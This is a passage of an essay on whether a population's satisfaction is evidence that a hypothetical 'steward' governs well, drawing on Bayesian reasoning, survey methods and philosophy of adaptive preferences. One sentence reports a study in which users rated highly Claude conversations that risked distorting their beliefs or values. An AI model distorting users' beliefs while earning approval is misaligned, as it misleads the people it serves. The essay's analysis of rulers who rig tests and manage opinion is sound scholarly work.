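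Finally, a bad steward might aim directly for high satisfaction, by spending money on whatever raises the score and hiding bad news. If high satisfaction has a probability of 0.95 under such a steward, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and belief in good rule drops slightly, from 50 to 49 per cent.

People who start with different opinions of the steward can still agree on these ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) counts this separation of disputes about what the evidence shows from disputes about what to believe beforehand among the theorem's main attractions. With a ratio of 1.125, the survey should hardly change anyone's opinion. A defender who was 90 per cent sure the steward was good becomes 91 per cent sure, and a critic who gave it a 20 per cent chance of being good now gives it 22 per cent.

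### Why a good steward may be less popular

Satisfaction can count against a ruler because a good steward, though it presumably wants people to be content, has other aims too, and some of them make it less popular. Suppose engineers find that a dam above a large town could fail within ten years. A good steward publishes their report, moves several thousand people and raises taxes to pay for repairs. A steward interested only in the next survey hides the report, and may go undetected for years. If honesty reduced the probability of high satisfaction under a good steward to 0.7, the ratio would be 0.7 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74, and high satisfaction would lower belief in good rule to 42 per cent.

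Teaching provides a milder example. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the random assignment of students to professors to compare students' results in the current course and in later ones. Students whose professors got good results in the first mathematics course did significantly worse in related courses afterwards. Students' evaluations of their professors predicted achievement in the current course but predicted later achievement poorly. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values.

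Some human rulers have aimed at popularity directly. Guriev and Treisman (2018), in *Informational Autocrats*, describe dictators who use little violence and instead convince the public of their competence by spreading propaganda and by censoring or buying off the well-informed. In a draft of that work, Guriev and Treisman say that citizens come to believe in the ruler "rationally but incorrectly". These citizens are sincere and reason sensibly, but from information the ruler has chosen.

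If such rulers succeed, openness should reduce their support. *What makes governments popular?* (Guriev and Treisman 2016) found that non-democratic governments had lower approval where the press was freer and more people had internet access, and higher approval where the government censored the internet. It found no such differences in democracies. *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) used polls from more than 140 countries and found that approval of autocrats was higher under covert censorship but fell when citizens recognised the censorship.

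These are correlations, and they concern approval of leaders more than satisfaction with life. The 2019 study also found that approval of autocrats depended on the economy, and that citizens' perceptions of the economy followed the objective figures, though imperfectly. Approval therefore still depended on performance despite censorship, so 0.95 is probably too high for most human dictators.

### When complaint is better evidence than contentment

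Now suppose the survey finds that most people are dissatisfied. The probability of this finding is 0.1 under a good steward. Under a bad steward, it is 0.7 if people do not adapt, 0.2 if they do, and 0.05 if the steward aims at satisfaction. If we again start from even odds, the results are as follows.

| Assumption about the bad steward | Belief in good rule after high satisfaction | Odds of bad rule after low satisfaction | Belief in good rule after low satisfaction |
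|---|---|---|---|
| People do not adapt | 75% | 7 to 1 | 12.5% |
| People adapt | 53% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| The steward aims at satisfaction | 49% | 1 to 2 | 67% |

When people adapt, their contentment raises an observer's belief in good rule by 3 percentage points, and their complaint lowers it by 17. The effects must be unequal because the observer expects high satisfaction with a probability of 0.85 and low satisfaction with a probability of 0.15. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Otherwise, people could predict how their beliefs would change and should have changed them already. Here the expected gain (0.85 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.15 × 17).

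If the probability of high satisfaction is 0.9 under a good steward and between 0.1 and 0.9 under a bad one, complaint shifts the odds more than contentment does. Complaint becomes weaker evidence as the probability under a bad steward rises. At 0.9, good and bad stewards are equally likely to have a satisfied population, so the survey provides no evidence whatever its result. Above 0.9, complaint counts in the steward's favour, because a discontented population suggests that nobody has been managing its mood.

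An observer may not know whether a bad steward would aim at satisfaction or merely benefit from adaptation. On these figures, high satisfaction is evidence of a bad steward only if the observer thinks more than two-thirds of bad stewards would aim at it, since the average probability of high satisfaction under a bad steward then exceeds the 0.9 for a good one. For a less suspicious observer, contentment is still slight evidence of a good steward, and complaint is evidence of a bad one.

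Neither critics nor defenders of the steward may count both contentment and complaint as evidence for their own view. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a woman's wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they said witches take care to seem virtuous. A critic reasons the same way if she takes contentment as a sign of manipulation and complaint as a sign of misrule, and so does a defender who takes contentment as proof of good government and complaint as proof of free speech.

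People can also easily give complaints too much weight. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) argues that people's beliefs tilt towards theories with rare but strong confirmations and frequent but weak disconfirmations, even when the theories are false. One example is the belief that more babies are born at full moon. A busy night under a full moon seems to confirm it strongly, while a busy night without one hardly seems to count against it. The theory that the steward governs badly is similar. People remember the year of protests, while a quiet year hardly seems to count against the theory. But if people adapt, each satisfied survey multiplies the odds of good rule by 1.125, and six independent ones would slightly more than cancel a dissatisfied one. In practice, surveys of the same country in successive years are far from independent, so the quiet years count for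 less than this.

### What a further test adds

A survey showing that the population is satisfied leaves the probability of good rule at 53 per cent, so an observer needs other evidence to judge the steward. Suppose foreign inspectors compare hospital deaths with those in similar countries. Good stewards pass this test with a probability of 0.8 and bad ones with a probability of 0.2, so a pass multiplies the odds of good rule by 4 and a failure divides them by 4. The odds after the survey were 1.125 to 1. A pass raises them to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent, and a failure lowers them to 0.28 to 1, or 22 per cent.

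If the steward keeps the death records and can secure a pass however many patients die, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 53 per cent. Scott Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* gives an everyday example. A group considers an activity that will work only if everyone really wants to do it. Several people say how great it will be, and anyone with doubts would find it awkward to admit them. The group goes ahead and the activity goes badly. Their agreement was weak evidence that everyone wanted to do it, because nobody could easily have disagreed.

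When only bad stewards rig a test, passing it can be evidence against a steward. If good stewards leave the records alone and pass with a probability of 0.8, while bad ones falsify them and always pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers the probability that the steward is good from 53 to 47 per cent.

Multiplying 1.125 by 4 assumes that the survey and the test are independent once we know whether the steward is good or bad. Among bad stewards, for example, those with satisfied populations must be no more likely than the others to pass the test. This is roughly true if the inspectors count deaths themselves, but not if they ask citizens whether the hospitals are good, because a steward that controls the news can produce favourable answers to both questions. In the extreme case, the test only rewords the survey question, so anyone who has seen the survey result can predict the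 test result and learns nothing from it.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show how badly simply multiplying the evidence from each witness can go wrong. In their model of a police line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses then choose the suspect 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because so much agreement suggests that something is wrong with the line-up.

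The same thing can happen with tests of a steward. Suppose one bad steward in ten controls what citizens know, and so passes every test that relies on their answers. Other bad stewards pass each test with probability one in nine, which keeps a bad steward's overall probability of passing any single test at 0.2. Good stewards still pass each test with probability 0.8.

| Result | Likelihood ratio if the tests are independent | Likelihood ratio if one bad steward in ten controls the answers |
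|---|---|---|
| Passes one test out of one | 4 | 4 |
| Passes two out of two | 16 | 5.8 |
| Passes three out of three | 64 | 5.1 |
| Passes two out of three | 4 | 13 |

If some bad stewards can control the answers, passing three tests is slightly weaker evidence of a good steward than passing two, and failing one of the three is much stronger evidence than passing them all. A good steward will often fail one of three honest tests, while a steward that controls the answers never fails any. Gunn and colleagues find the same logic in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him to death. However, a steward that understood this reasoning could fail one test on purpose. Tests that rely on different sources are safer, because a steward would have to corrupt each source separately.

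### Levels, changes and differences between groups

A satisfaction survey can provide evidence about how satisfied people are, how their satisfaction has changed over time and how it differs between groups. Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, so each deserves its own likelihood ratio. But we can't simply multiply the ratios, because all three kinds of evidence come from the same people's answers.

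High satisfaction tends to go with good government. Helliwell and Huang, in *How's Your Government?*, found that differences in life satisfaction between countries were more closely linked to several World Bank measures of government quality than to income per head. But satisfaction also reflects what the ruler inherited, such as a gas field.

Studying changes within countries removes the effect of anything about them that stays the same. In *Empirical Linkages between Good Government and National Well-being*, Helliwell, Huang and colleagues (2014) studied 157 countries from 2005 to 2012. They measured how well each government delivered services by combining scores for effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption. Among the ten countries where delivery improved most, average life evaluations rose in all except Myanmar and Rwanda. Among the ten where it worsened most,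 they fell in all except Venezuela, Austria and Kuwait.

By these counts, a rise in satisfaction is about 2.7 times as likely when government is improving as when it is worsening (0.8 ÷ 0.3), and a fall is about 3.5 times as likely when it is worsening as when it is improving (0.7 ÷ 0.2). The first figure is close to the ratio of 3 in the steward example without adaptation, perhaps because people had not had time to get used to the changes. But twenty countries, chosen because they changed most, are a small and unusual sample. The governance scores also rest partly on surveys of citizens, whose mood could affect both those scores and reported satisfaction. The counts also cover only whether government improved or worsened, and a government that is improving can still be bad.

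Changes in satisfaction were linked to the delivery of services but not to democratic quality, which the researchers measured by combining political stability with citizens' ability to take part in politics and hold the government to account. Rising satisfaction in the steward's country might therefore be fair evidence that the hospitals and courts had improved, but hardly any evidence about the loss of parliament.

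The timing of surveys also matters. Comparing the steward's first year with its twentieth would miss any dip in satisfaction from which people had since recovered, while annual surveys would show it. Surveys taken soon after a measure takes effect are useful because people have not yet done most of their adapting. They can still mislead when a good policy makes people aware of what they lack, as with the women in Andhra Pradesh who began demanding clean water.

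Differences between groups can expose harms that barely affect the average. If the steward confiscated the land of one family in twenty and their satisfaction fell by three points out of ten, the national average would fall by only 0.15 points. Comparing those families with their neighbours would show the full three-point drop, and the gas field could not explain it because both groups live in the same country. Other gaps are weaker evidence of bad rule. Helliwell and colleagues cite research showing that people in rich democracies are happier when the party they prefer is in power, so a gap between a government's supporters and its opponents may reflect only the election result.

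Equal satisfaction reports from two groups don't prove equal treatment either. Sen discusses the observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family is doing. If wives in the steward's country described their families' welfare instead of their own, husbands and wives could report equal satisfaction even where the wives got less food and medical care.

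## Correcting answers for lowered standards

If a woman calls her life satisfactory only because she expects little, researchers may be able to find out by asking her to rate someone else's. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a way to do this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings reveal differences in people's standards, which researchers can then correct for. If the health researchers near Calcutta had asked widows and widowers to rate the same invented sick person, they could have checked whether the widows really had a different idea of illness.

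### Five people without clean water

To measure people's influence over their government, King and colleagues asked respondents how much say they had in getting it to deal with issues that interested them. The possible answers were no say at all (1), little say (2), some say (3), a lot of say (4) and unlimited say (5).

Respondents then answered the same question about five invented people, none of whom has clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and will probably win. Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has promised to help, but thinks her vote would be pointless because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could do something, but have said that industrial development matters more. Moses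 cannot vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

The simplest correction replaces a respondent's answer about herself with its place among her ratings of the others. If researchers use only Moses, Jane and Alison, there are seven possible places. She scores 1 if she rates herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between Moses and Jane, 4 if level with Jane, 5 if between Jane and Alison, 6 if level with Alison and 7 if above her. With all five people, there are eleven. If she gives two of them the same rating, researchers may only be able to narrow her place to a range.

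Suppose two women in the steward's country both report having "some say". One is an engineer who moved there last year from the neighboring country with the elected government and now advises the water authority. The other is a farm worker who grew up under the steward.

| Respondent | Moses | Jane | Alison | Herself | Corrected place (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
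| Farm worker | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The farm worker thinks that even Moses has a little say, and that Jane, whose vote can't change anything, has a lot. By her own standards, the farm worker has less say than Jane, while the engineer has more. An ordinary survey would have treated the farm worker and the engineer as equally influential.

The places show only an order. To estimate distances, let y be a woman's rating of herself, m her rating of Moses and a her rating of Alison. If Moses counts as 0 and Alison as 1, her own position is

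(y − m) ÷ (a − m).

The engineer's position is (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.67, and the farm worker's is (3 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.33. This calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from "no say" to "little say" is as big a change as going from "a lot" to "unlimited".

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found that most people depart only slightly from equal steps. They also re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on well-being. Plausible departures from equal steps could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the results, and could greatly change the relative sizes of effects, such as the harm done by unemployment compared with the benefit of extra income. A defender would need such a comparison to argue that the steward's citizens had gained more from higher incomes than they had lost through unemployment.

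### China and Mexico

In June 2002, interviewers put the questions about political influence to 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did.

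King and colleagues compared how much say Chinese and Mexican respondents of the same age, sex and education thought they had. The unit was one standard deviation of this perceived say among such people. The Chinese respondents were 0.67 units ahead of the Mexicans before correction and 0.36 units behind after it. Both differences were about four or more times their standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Chinese respondents applied lower standards at every step of the scale. For example, they needed about one unit less influence than the Mexicans did to answer "little" instead of "none".

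The simpler correction, using places, also reversed the order of the two countries, and it put 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents below Moses. That figure is a little suspicious, because it is hard to have less influence than a man who has no vote and whom nobody in government cares about. Some of these respondents may have judged themselves more harshly than they judged Moses, in which case the correction went too far. The surveys were also trials for later national ones, so the provinces were only meant to be roughly representative.

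King and colleagues were able to check the method better in a survey of eyesight in China and Slovakia. Respondents said how much difficulty they had in recognising someone across a road, and half of them also took an eye test. In the test, Chinese respondents could on average see at 6 metres what a person with normal sight sees at 10.8 metres. For Slovaks the figure was 8.0 metres. The uncorrected answers showed practically no difference between the countries, but the corrected answers, like the test, showed that the Chinese respondents had worse sight.

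### Lower standards under authoritarian rule

The Chinese respondents might have had low standards because of how China was governed, or for some other reason. Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used anchoring vignettes to find out. Surveys regularly find that people in authoritarian countries think better of their governments than people in democracies do. Researchers usually explain this by saying that respondents lie, propaganda has persuaded them, or authoritarian governments perform better. Zhou proposed that people may instead expect less because, without a credible opposition or a free press, they see fewer of their government's failings. In democracies, people whose candidates lost may judge the winners more severely.

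Zhou first ran an online survey in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in the authoritarian countries applied lower standards when reporting how much they trusted the government and how responsive it was, and the difference was clearest between full autocracies and full democracies. Zhou's abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so we cannot tell from it how much of these governments' apparent popularity comes from lenient judgement.

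Zhou then surveyed Beijing and Taipei, which share a language and much of their culture but have different political systems. The cities also differ in wealth and the speed of their economic growth, so comparing them cannot easily separate the three possible causes of lower standards. As a further check, Zhou examined Taiwan's economic history and concluded that fast economic growth, not authoritarian rule, probably causes the lower standards.

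If Zhou is right, lenient citizens are not in themselves a sign of a bad ruler. A good steward that made its country rich quickly would have lenient citizens, and so would a mediocre one that inherited a gas field. The gas could improve the mediocre steward's survey results both by paying for hospitals and by making people less demanding. Once growth slowed, people might become stricter and the steward's approval might fall, even though it was governing as before. Correcting for standards would remove the effect of these changes in strictness, both during fast growth and after it.

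### Whether people judge others as they judge themselves

The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that each respondent applies the same standard to herself as to the invented people. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents understand each description as showing the same level of whatever the question is about, apart from random differences.

Grol-Prokopczyk (2014) explains in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* that vignette equivalence could fail if people in a poor country thought an obese character healthy because he evidently has enough to eat, while people in a rich country thought of diabetes. As an example of inconsistent responses, she cites studies in which older people seemed to judge invented patients as if the patients were younger than themselves. Correcting for those ratings led to the implausible result that health does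 not decline with age. Her experiment with 1,765 Americans suggested that surveys can reduce this problem by stating the characters' ages more prominently.

Researchers can test vignette equivalence by checking whether different groups see the same gap between two invented people. To test response consistency, they need an objective measure, such as walking speed or a memory test. They compare people's answers about themselves with their measured abilities to infer the standards behind those answers, and then check whether people rate the invented people by the same standards.

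The method has often failed these tests. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, rejected both assumptions for older English people's reports of their physical and mental functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, studied people aged fifty and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, so the researchers concluded that vignettes could not correct those comparisons. The results were better within countries, and vignette equivalence held in most of the African countries and in India.

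Better descriptions may not solve the problem. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, found that the two assumptions partly conflict. A detailed description helps readers imagine the same person, but it also makes that person less like the readers, who may then judge her by a different standard from the one they use for themselves. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, a study of refugees from varied backgrounds, found that corrected answers were more comparable across groups. However, in about 30 per cent of the data, respondents had ranked the invented people in an unexpected order.

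These failures cast some doubt on the comparison of China with Mexico, since the method seems least reliable between countries. There is also no objective test, like an eye chart, for checking corrected answers about political influence or satisfaction. In the steward's country, it would be safer to compare the families who lost their land with their neighbours than the whole population with foreigners. Age could still cause problems, because a woman of twenty-two who has never seen an election may not realise how much influence Alison is about to have.

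Vignettes can also make answers more comparable before any correction. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, found that people defined the scale more similarly if they rated the invented people before themselves. King had earlier advised asking people about themselves first.

### When people's use of the scale changes over time

Researchers have applied similar methods to satisfaction itself. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Respondents differed substantially in how they used the scale, and these differences were related to their demographic characteristics. Some gaps in reported satisfaction between groups may therefore be partly due to differences in how they use the scale.

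Judging a ruler's record also involves comparing satisfaction over time. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) consider why average satisfaction often stays flat for decades while countries grow richer. As with a score that recovers after a loss, either people's feelings have adapted (the "hedonic treadmill") or people now use the scale differently (what Prati and Senik call "rescaling"). Here, rescaling would mean that people feel better but grade their lives more strictly because their idea of the best possible life has improved. Prati and Senik say that no study has conclusively separated the two explanations.

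Prati and Senik work out what would follow if rescaling were the explanation. They use surveys that ask people how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were some years ago. Suppose the steward's citizens averaged 7 out of 10 in its first year and 7 again in its twentieth. In the twentieth year, they also say that they would put their satisfaction in the first year at 9. If they remember correctly, the feeling they once called a 7 is one they would now call a 9, so their grading has become two points more generous. On the scale they used in the first year, they would now score only

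7 + (7 − 9) = 5.

This version of the calculation assumes that every point on the scale has shifted by the same amount. Prati and Senik also try a version in which the scale stretches or shrinks.

American surveys from 1959 to 2008 show a substantial rise in satisfaction once the answers are corrected for stricter grading. In Ukraine, reported satisfaction was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show a significant fall after the Russian invasion. Most of the people asked also said that the meaning of 0 and 10 had changed for them. A steady average in the steward's country could therefore hide a large loss. But if the hedonic treadmill is the better explanation, people's feelings did stay level, and the correction would show a change that never happened.

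The American result may be compatible with Zhou's because the two studies asked about different things. Prati and Senik, who asked about life, think that people grade more strictly as life improves, while Zhou, who asked about government, thinks that fast growth makes them more lenient. Someone whose income has doubled might expect more from her own life and still give the government credit for the increase.

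Corrections of this kind also depend on memory. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), a study of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France, found that people on average understate how happy they used to be and overstate how much their lives have improved. Prati and Senik's newer method allows for an average memory error, but assumes that it stays the same however long ago the period was. The Ontario smokers revised their memories after the ban, which suggests that the error may also depend on what a government has just done. If citizens remember the time before the steward as worse than it was, the correction will make the steward's record look too good.

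### A desire that has disappeared

Anchoring vignettes can show that someone has lowered her standards, but not that she has stopped wanting something. For example, the survey might ask the woman who once hoped to sit in parliament about an invented woman, Vera. Vera had the same ambition, lost her chance when the steward abolished parliament, and still minds. People in the country next door rate Vera's satisfaction at 4 out of 10.

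If the real woman still wants a seat but has lowered her standards, she might rate both Vera and herself 7. Researchers would see that she is about as satisfied as Vera and correct her answer to 4. If she no longer wants a seat, she might rate herself 7 but Vera 4, because Vera wants something she can't have. Her standards match those of the people next door, so researchers would leave her 7 unchanged. They wouldn't correct the answer of Elster's fox either. He could agree that a fox who longs for unreachable grapes is miserable, and truthfully add that he doesn't want them himself.

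The result depends on her judging Vera's life by Vera's wishes. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) told participants to rate invented people's satisfaction from those people's point of view, even if their own values differed. Without that instruction, a woman who had lost interest in politics might give Vera a 7 because she saw little to be sad about. Researchers would then mistake her changed desire for a lowered standard. They would make the same mistake about someone who had never cared about politics under any government.

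Asking about influence instead of satisfaction avoids part of the problem. A woman who doesn't want a say in government can still report that she has none. But her answer is useful only if she knows how much say she has, and King and colleagues' statistical model assumes that people perceive their own situation correctly on average.

### What a ruler would have to influence

A steward could not defeat the correction just by making everyone more lenient, because people would be as lenient towards the invented Moses and Vera as towards themselves. It would have to change what people say about themselves without changing how they rate Moses and Vera, or change what the descriptions mean to them.

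One way would be to mislead people about their own situation. If the steward answered every petition with a warm personal letter and then did what it had always intended, people might sincerely overestimate their influence while still seeing that Moses had none. Another would be to teach people to judge themselves by a different standard from the one they apply to others. Schools could teach that foreigners need elections because their governments are corrupt, whereas people at home have a say whenever the steward studies their needs. Pupils who believed this would rate Jane low and themselves high, which would violate response consistency.

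Changing what the descriptions mean would probably be harder. *Overselling democracy–claiming legitimacy?* (2022) studied governments that exaggerate how closely they follow democratic procedures. People with authoritarian ideas of democracy rated such governments as more democratic, while people with liberal ideas became more critical of them. The study assumes that the governments' claims did not create these ideas, so it is not evidence that a ruler can change what people understand by democracy. A steward that had run the schools for twenty years would at least have had the opportunity to do so. If it had taught some citizens that signing a petition is the highest form of political power, they would think Imelda had more say than other citizens think she has, and vignette equivalence would fail.

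The steward might not need to do any of this, because the correction cannot detect a desire that people have lost.

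## Asking what people would want if they had more options

Elster's fox says he doesn't want the grapes, but he would probably eat them if someone lowered the vine. His behaviour would reveal a desire that anchoring vignettes miss. Philosophers often judge contentment this way, and we can call their method the counterfactual desire test. Under this test, a person's contentment with life x is evidence that she loses nothing by lacking an alternative y only if she would still choose x if y were available to her and she understood it.

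Suppose a person can choose x but not y. The test concerns what she would prefer if y were also available. An interviewer who asks her now whether she would like y learns what she prefers while y is unavailable, and her preferences may change when her options do. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster makes a similar comparison part of his account of autonomous wants. If a person's wants are autonomous, changing her options does not reverse her preference between x and y, though the preference may weaken into indifference.

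| Prefers while y is closed | Prefers once y is open and understood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | She is content with x for reasons other than lacking y |
| x | y | Her preference for x is adaptive |
| y | y | She really wants y, even if she has learnt to be satisfied without it |
| y | x | She wants y because she cannot have it |

An interviewer can distinguish the cases in the first two rows from those in the last two, but not the contented person in the first row from the fox in the second.

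She must also understand y, because people often choose things they know too little about. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the opposite example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it.

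Suppose a woman who was eighteen when the steward closed the universities now runs a pumping station and says she is satisfied. To apply the test, we would reopen a university, let her find out what studying there is like, and see whether she enrols. Her satisfaction passes the test if she goes back to the pumping station and fails if she enrols. If it fails, she may still have been perfectly happy at the station, but her happiness was not evidence that she had lost nothing when the universities closed.

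### Which options to add

The result depends heavily on what y is. The woman at the pumping station would probably give up her job for a large private income from the gas field, but so would most people in well-governed countries. If y can be any life at all, almost everybody's contentment fails the test, whoever governs them. Almost everybody passes if y can only be another job in their own town, because they could already have taken one. In both cases, good and bad stewards get the same result, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

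Asking what people would want if they had more options is most useful for judging a ruler when the added options are ones the ruler took away or could have provided at a reasonable cost, such as a university but not a private income for everybody. But someone has to decide what cost is reasonable before asking, and that requires a view about what rulers owe people, which the answers cannot supply.

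Some options also change when many people get them. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, discusses positional goods, which by their nature only a few people can have. A seat in parliament is one. Nearly everyone in the steward's country might accept a seat if offered one, but no government could give them all one. The right alternative to ask about is the chance to stand for election when everyone else has the same chance, and fewer people might want that.

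Adding a new option can even change the existing ones. Suppose the steward opened the border and half of a young woman's friends left for the country next door. She might follow them, although she would never have left the town as it was. Her departure would show only that she preferred living abroad to staying in a town that half her friends had left.

### Options that create new desires

Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and Parfit will always give you one. Parfit meant this as an objection to the theory that a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains, but it is also a problem for the counterfactual test. If you have to try the drug to understand it, you will choose to continue, so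 your present contentment without it will fail the test even though you are not deprived.

A steward might have closed the casinos as well as the universities. If the casinos reopened, some people who had been happy at home would soon be unable to stay away. It would be perverse to conclude that they had been worse off without them, despite their contentment.

One possible repair is to count only desires that a person wants to have, which would exclude most addictions. Heathwood objects that some people live in the moment and never form attitudes towards their own desires, yet their lives are not worthless. Parfit instead counts people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or about large parts of them, but this has the same problem with people who have no such preferences. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for what a person finds truly appealing, not everything she is disposed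 to pursue. This would exclude an addict's desire for a drug that no longer appeals to her, even though she may go to great lengths to get it.

These repairs would let the test distinguish a university from a casino, even though both create desires. A student who discovers medieval poetry in her second year had no suppressed desire for it beforehand. Unlike the gambler, she is glad to have the new desire. Her choice to stay is therefore some evidence that closing the university deprived people of something good, even if none of them had wanted it.

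Acquired tastes are harder to assess because people may need years of preparation to benefit from them. Heathwood quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who says that giving him caviar now would not benefit him because his palate is untrained. Similarly, a woman who left school at twelve might gain nothing from a university place tomorrow, even if she would love it with more schooling. The steward could truthfully say that such people would not enjoy university, but it has run the schools for twenty years, so it may be responsible for their lack of preparation.

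### Wanting something because it is out of reach

People sometimes want a thing more because they can't have it. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive. A man might never think about living abroad until the steward closes the border, and then dream of it constantly. When the border reopens, he spends a week in the country next door, comes home and loses interest.

Elster finds these preferences baffling for anyone who thinks society should give people what they want. We respect a preference to give it a chance of being satisfied, but this one would vanish once the man got his wish. The American drivers who valued using their phones more when a ban was likely, but not certain, may have reacted similarly.

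Counteradaptive preferences, in which people want something because they can't have it, make complaints less reliable as evidence against a ruler. If we discount contentment that would disappear once a missing option became available, we should also discount longing that would disappear then.

It is also hard to decide when to observe people's choices after they gain new options. A count of border crossings in the first week after a border opened would include people who were about to lose interest in leaving. Elster lists obsession with novelty, and equally unreasonable resistance to it, among the influences that make preferences less autonomous. Some people will rush to a new option because it is new, and others will avoid it for the same reason. Waiting a few years would reduce both effects, but would also give the option more time to create new desires.

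### Whether a fully informed self could exist

The woman at the pumping station could memorize a university's timetable without knowing what it is like to study there. Philosophers who define a person's good by her informed desires have therefore required much more than knowledge of facts. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) sets out one strict version of the theory. In this version, something is good for me if and only if I would desire it once I had full information about every life available to me, could understand that information, had experienced all those lives, and was rational about means and ends.

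Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. He gave the example of a first kiss, which could happen in many different ways. After experiencing several of them, a person can no longer experience another as someone who has never been kissed. Similarly, someone who has voted for thirty years cannot find out what life under the steward is like for a woman who has never seen an election.

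Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument on the LessWrong forum, distinguishes two ways an informed self might sample the lives. In the serial version, she lives them one after another and remembers them all, so each life changes how she experiences the next. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting another. A first kiss can then still feel like a first, but her judgements from different lives may conflict, and it is unclear which should prevail.

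Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), in a review, explains it by contrasting lives with flavours of ice cream. A person can try liquorice and peach without becoming someone else. But she has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a different sort to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

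Rosati also doubts that a real person would have to care what such an adviser wanted. The adviser needs empathy to understand how blunt criticism hurts people, but a person who has no empathy may not care about the adviser's wishes. Peter Railton, who defends informed-desire theories, had tried to tie those wishes more closely to the actual person by making a person's good depend on what her informed self would want her actual self to want. For example, Griffin's informed self might love caviar but not want the untrained Griffin to have it.

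Heathwood points out that the informed self might despise her ignorant counterpart and wish her ill. We could stipulate that she wants what is good for the person she advises, but then our definition of a person's good would be circular. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. He may want his actual self to convert too, and his actual self may reasonably refuse.

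These arguments damage a definition of well-being more than a test of contentment. Norlin observes that Rosati does not prove that a fully informed adviser is impossible, and that her arguments do not affect theories that require only as much information as the person can take in. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being. To judge the closure of the universities, we need to compare a working life with a few years of study, and people who have done both can make that comparison reasonably well. If some well-informed people would choose to study and others would not, we can use a population survey to count both groups.

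David Enoch has asked why idealized desires should matter. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense, he says, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, its reading could not be wrong and the battery would not matter. He thinks philosophers who say that desires determine what is good likewise have no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. We can avoid this dispute when we use the test as evidence about a ruler. Whether the ruler governed well does not depend on what citizens would choose, so we have the same reason to make the test more accurate as we have to replace the watch's battery.

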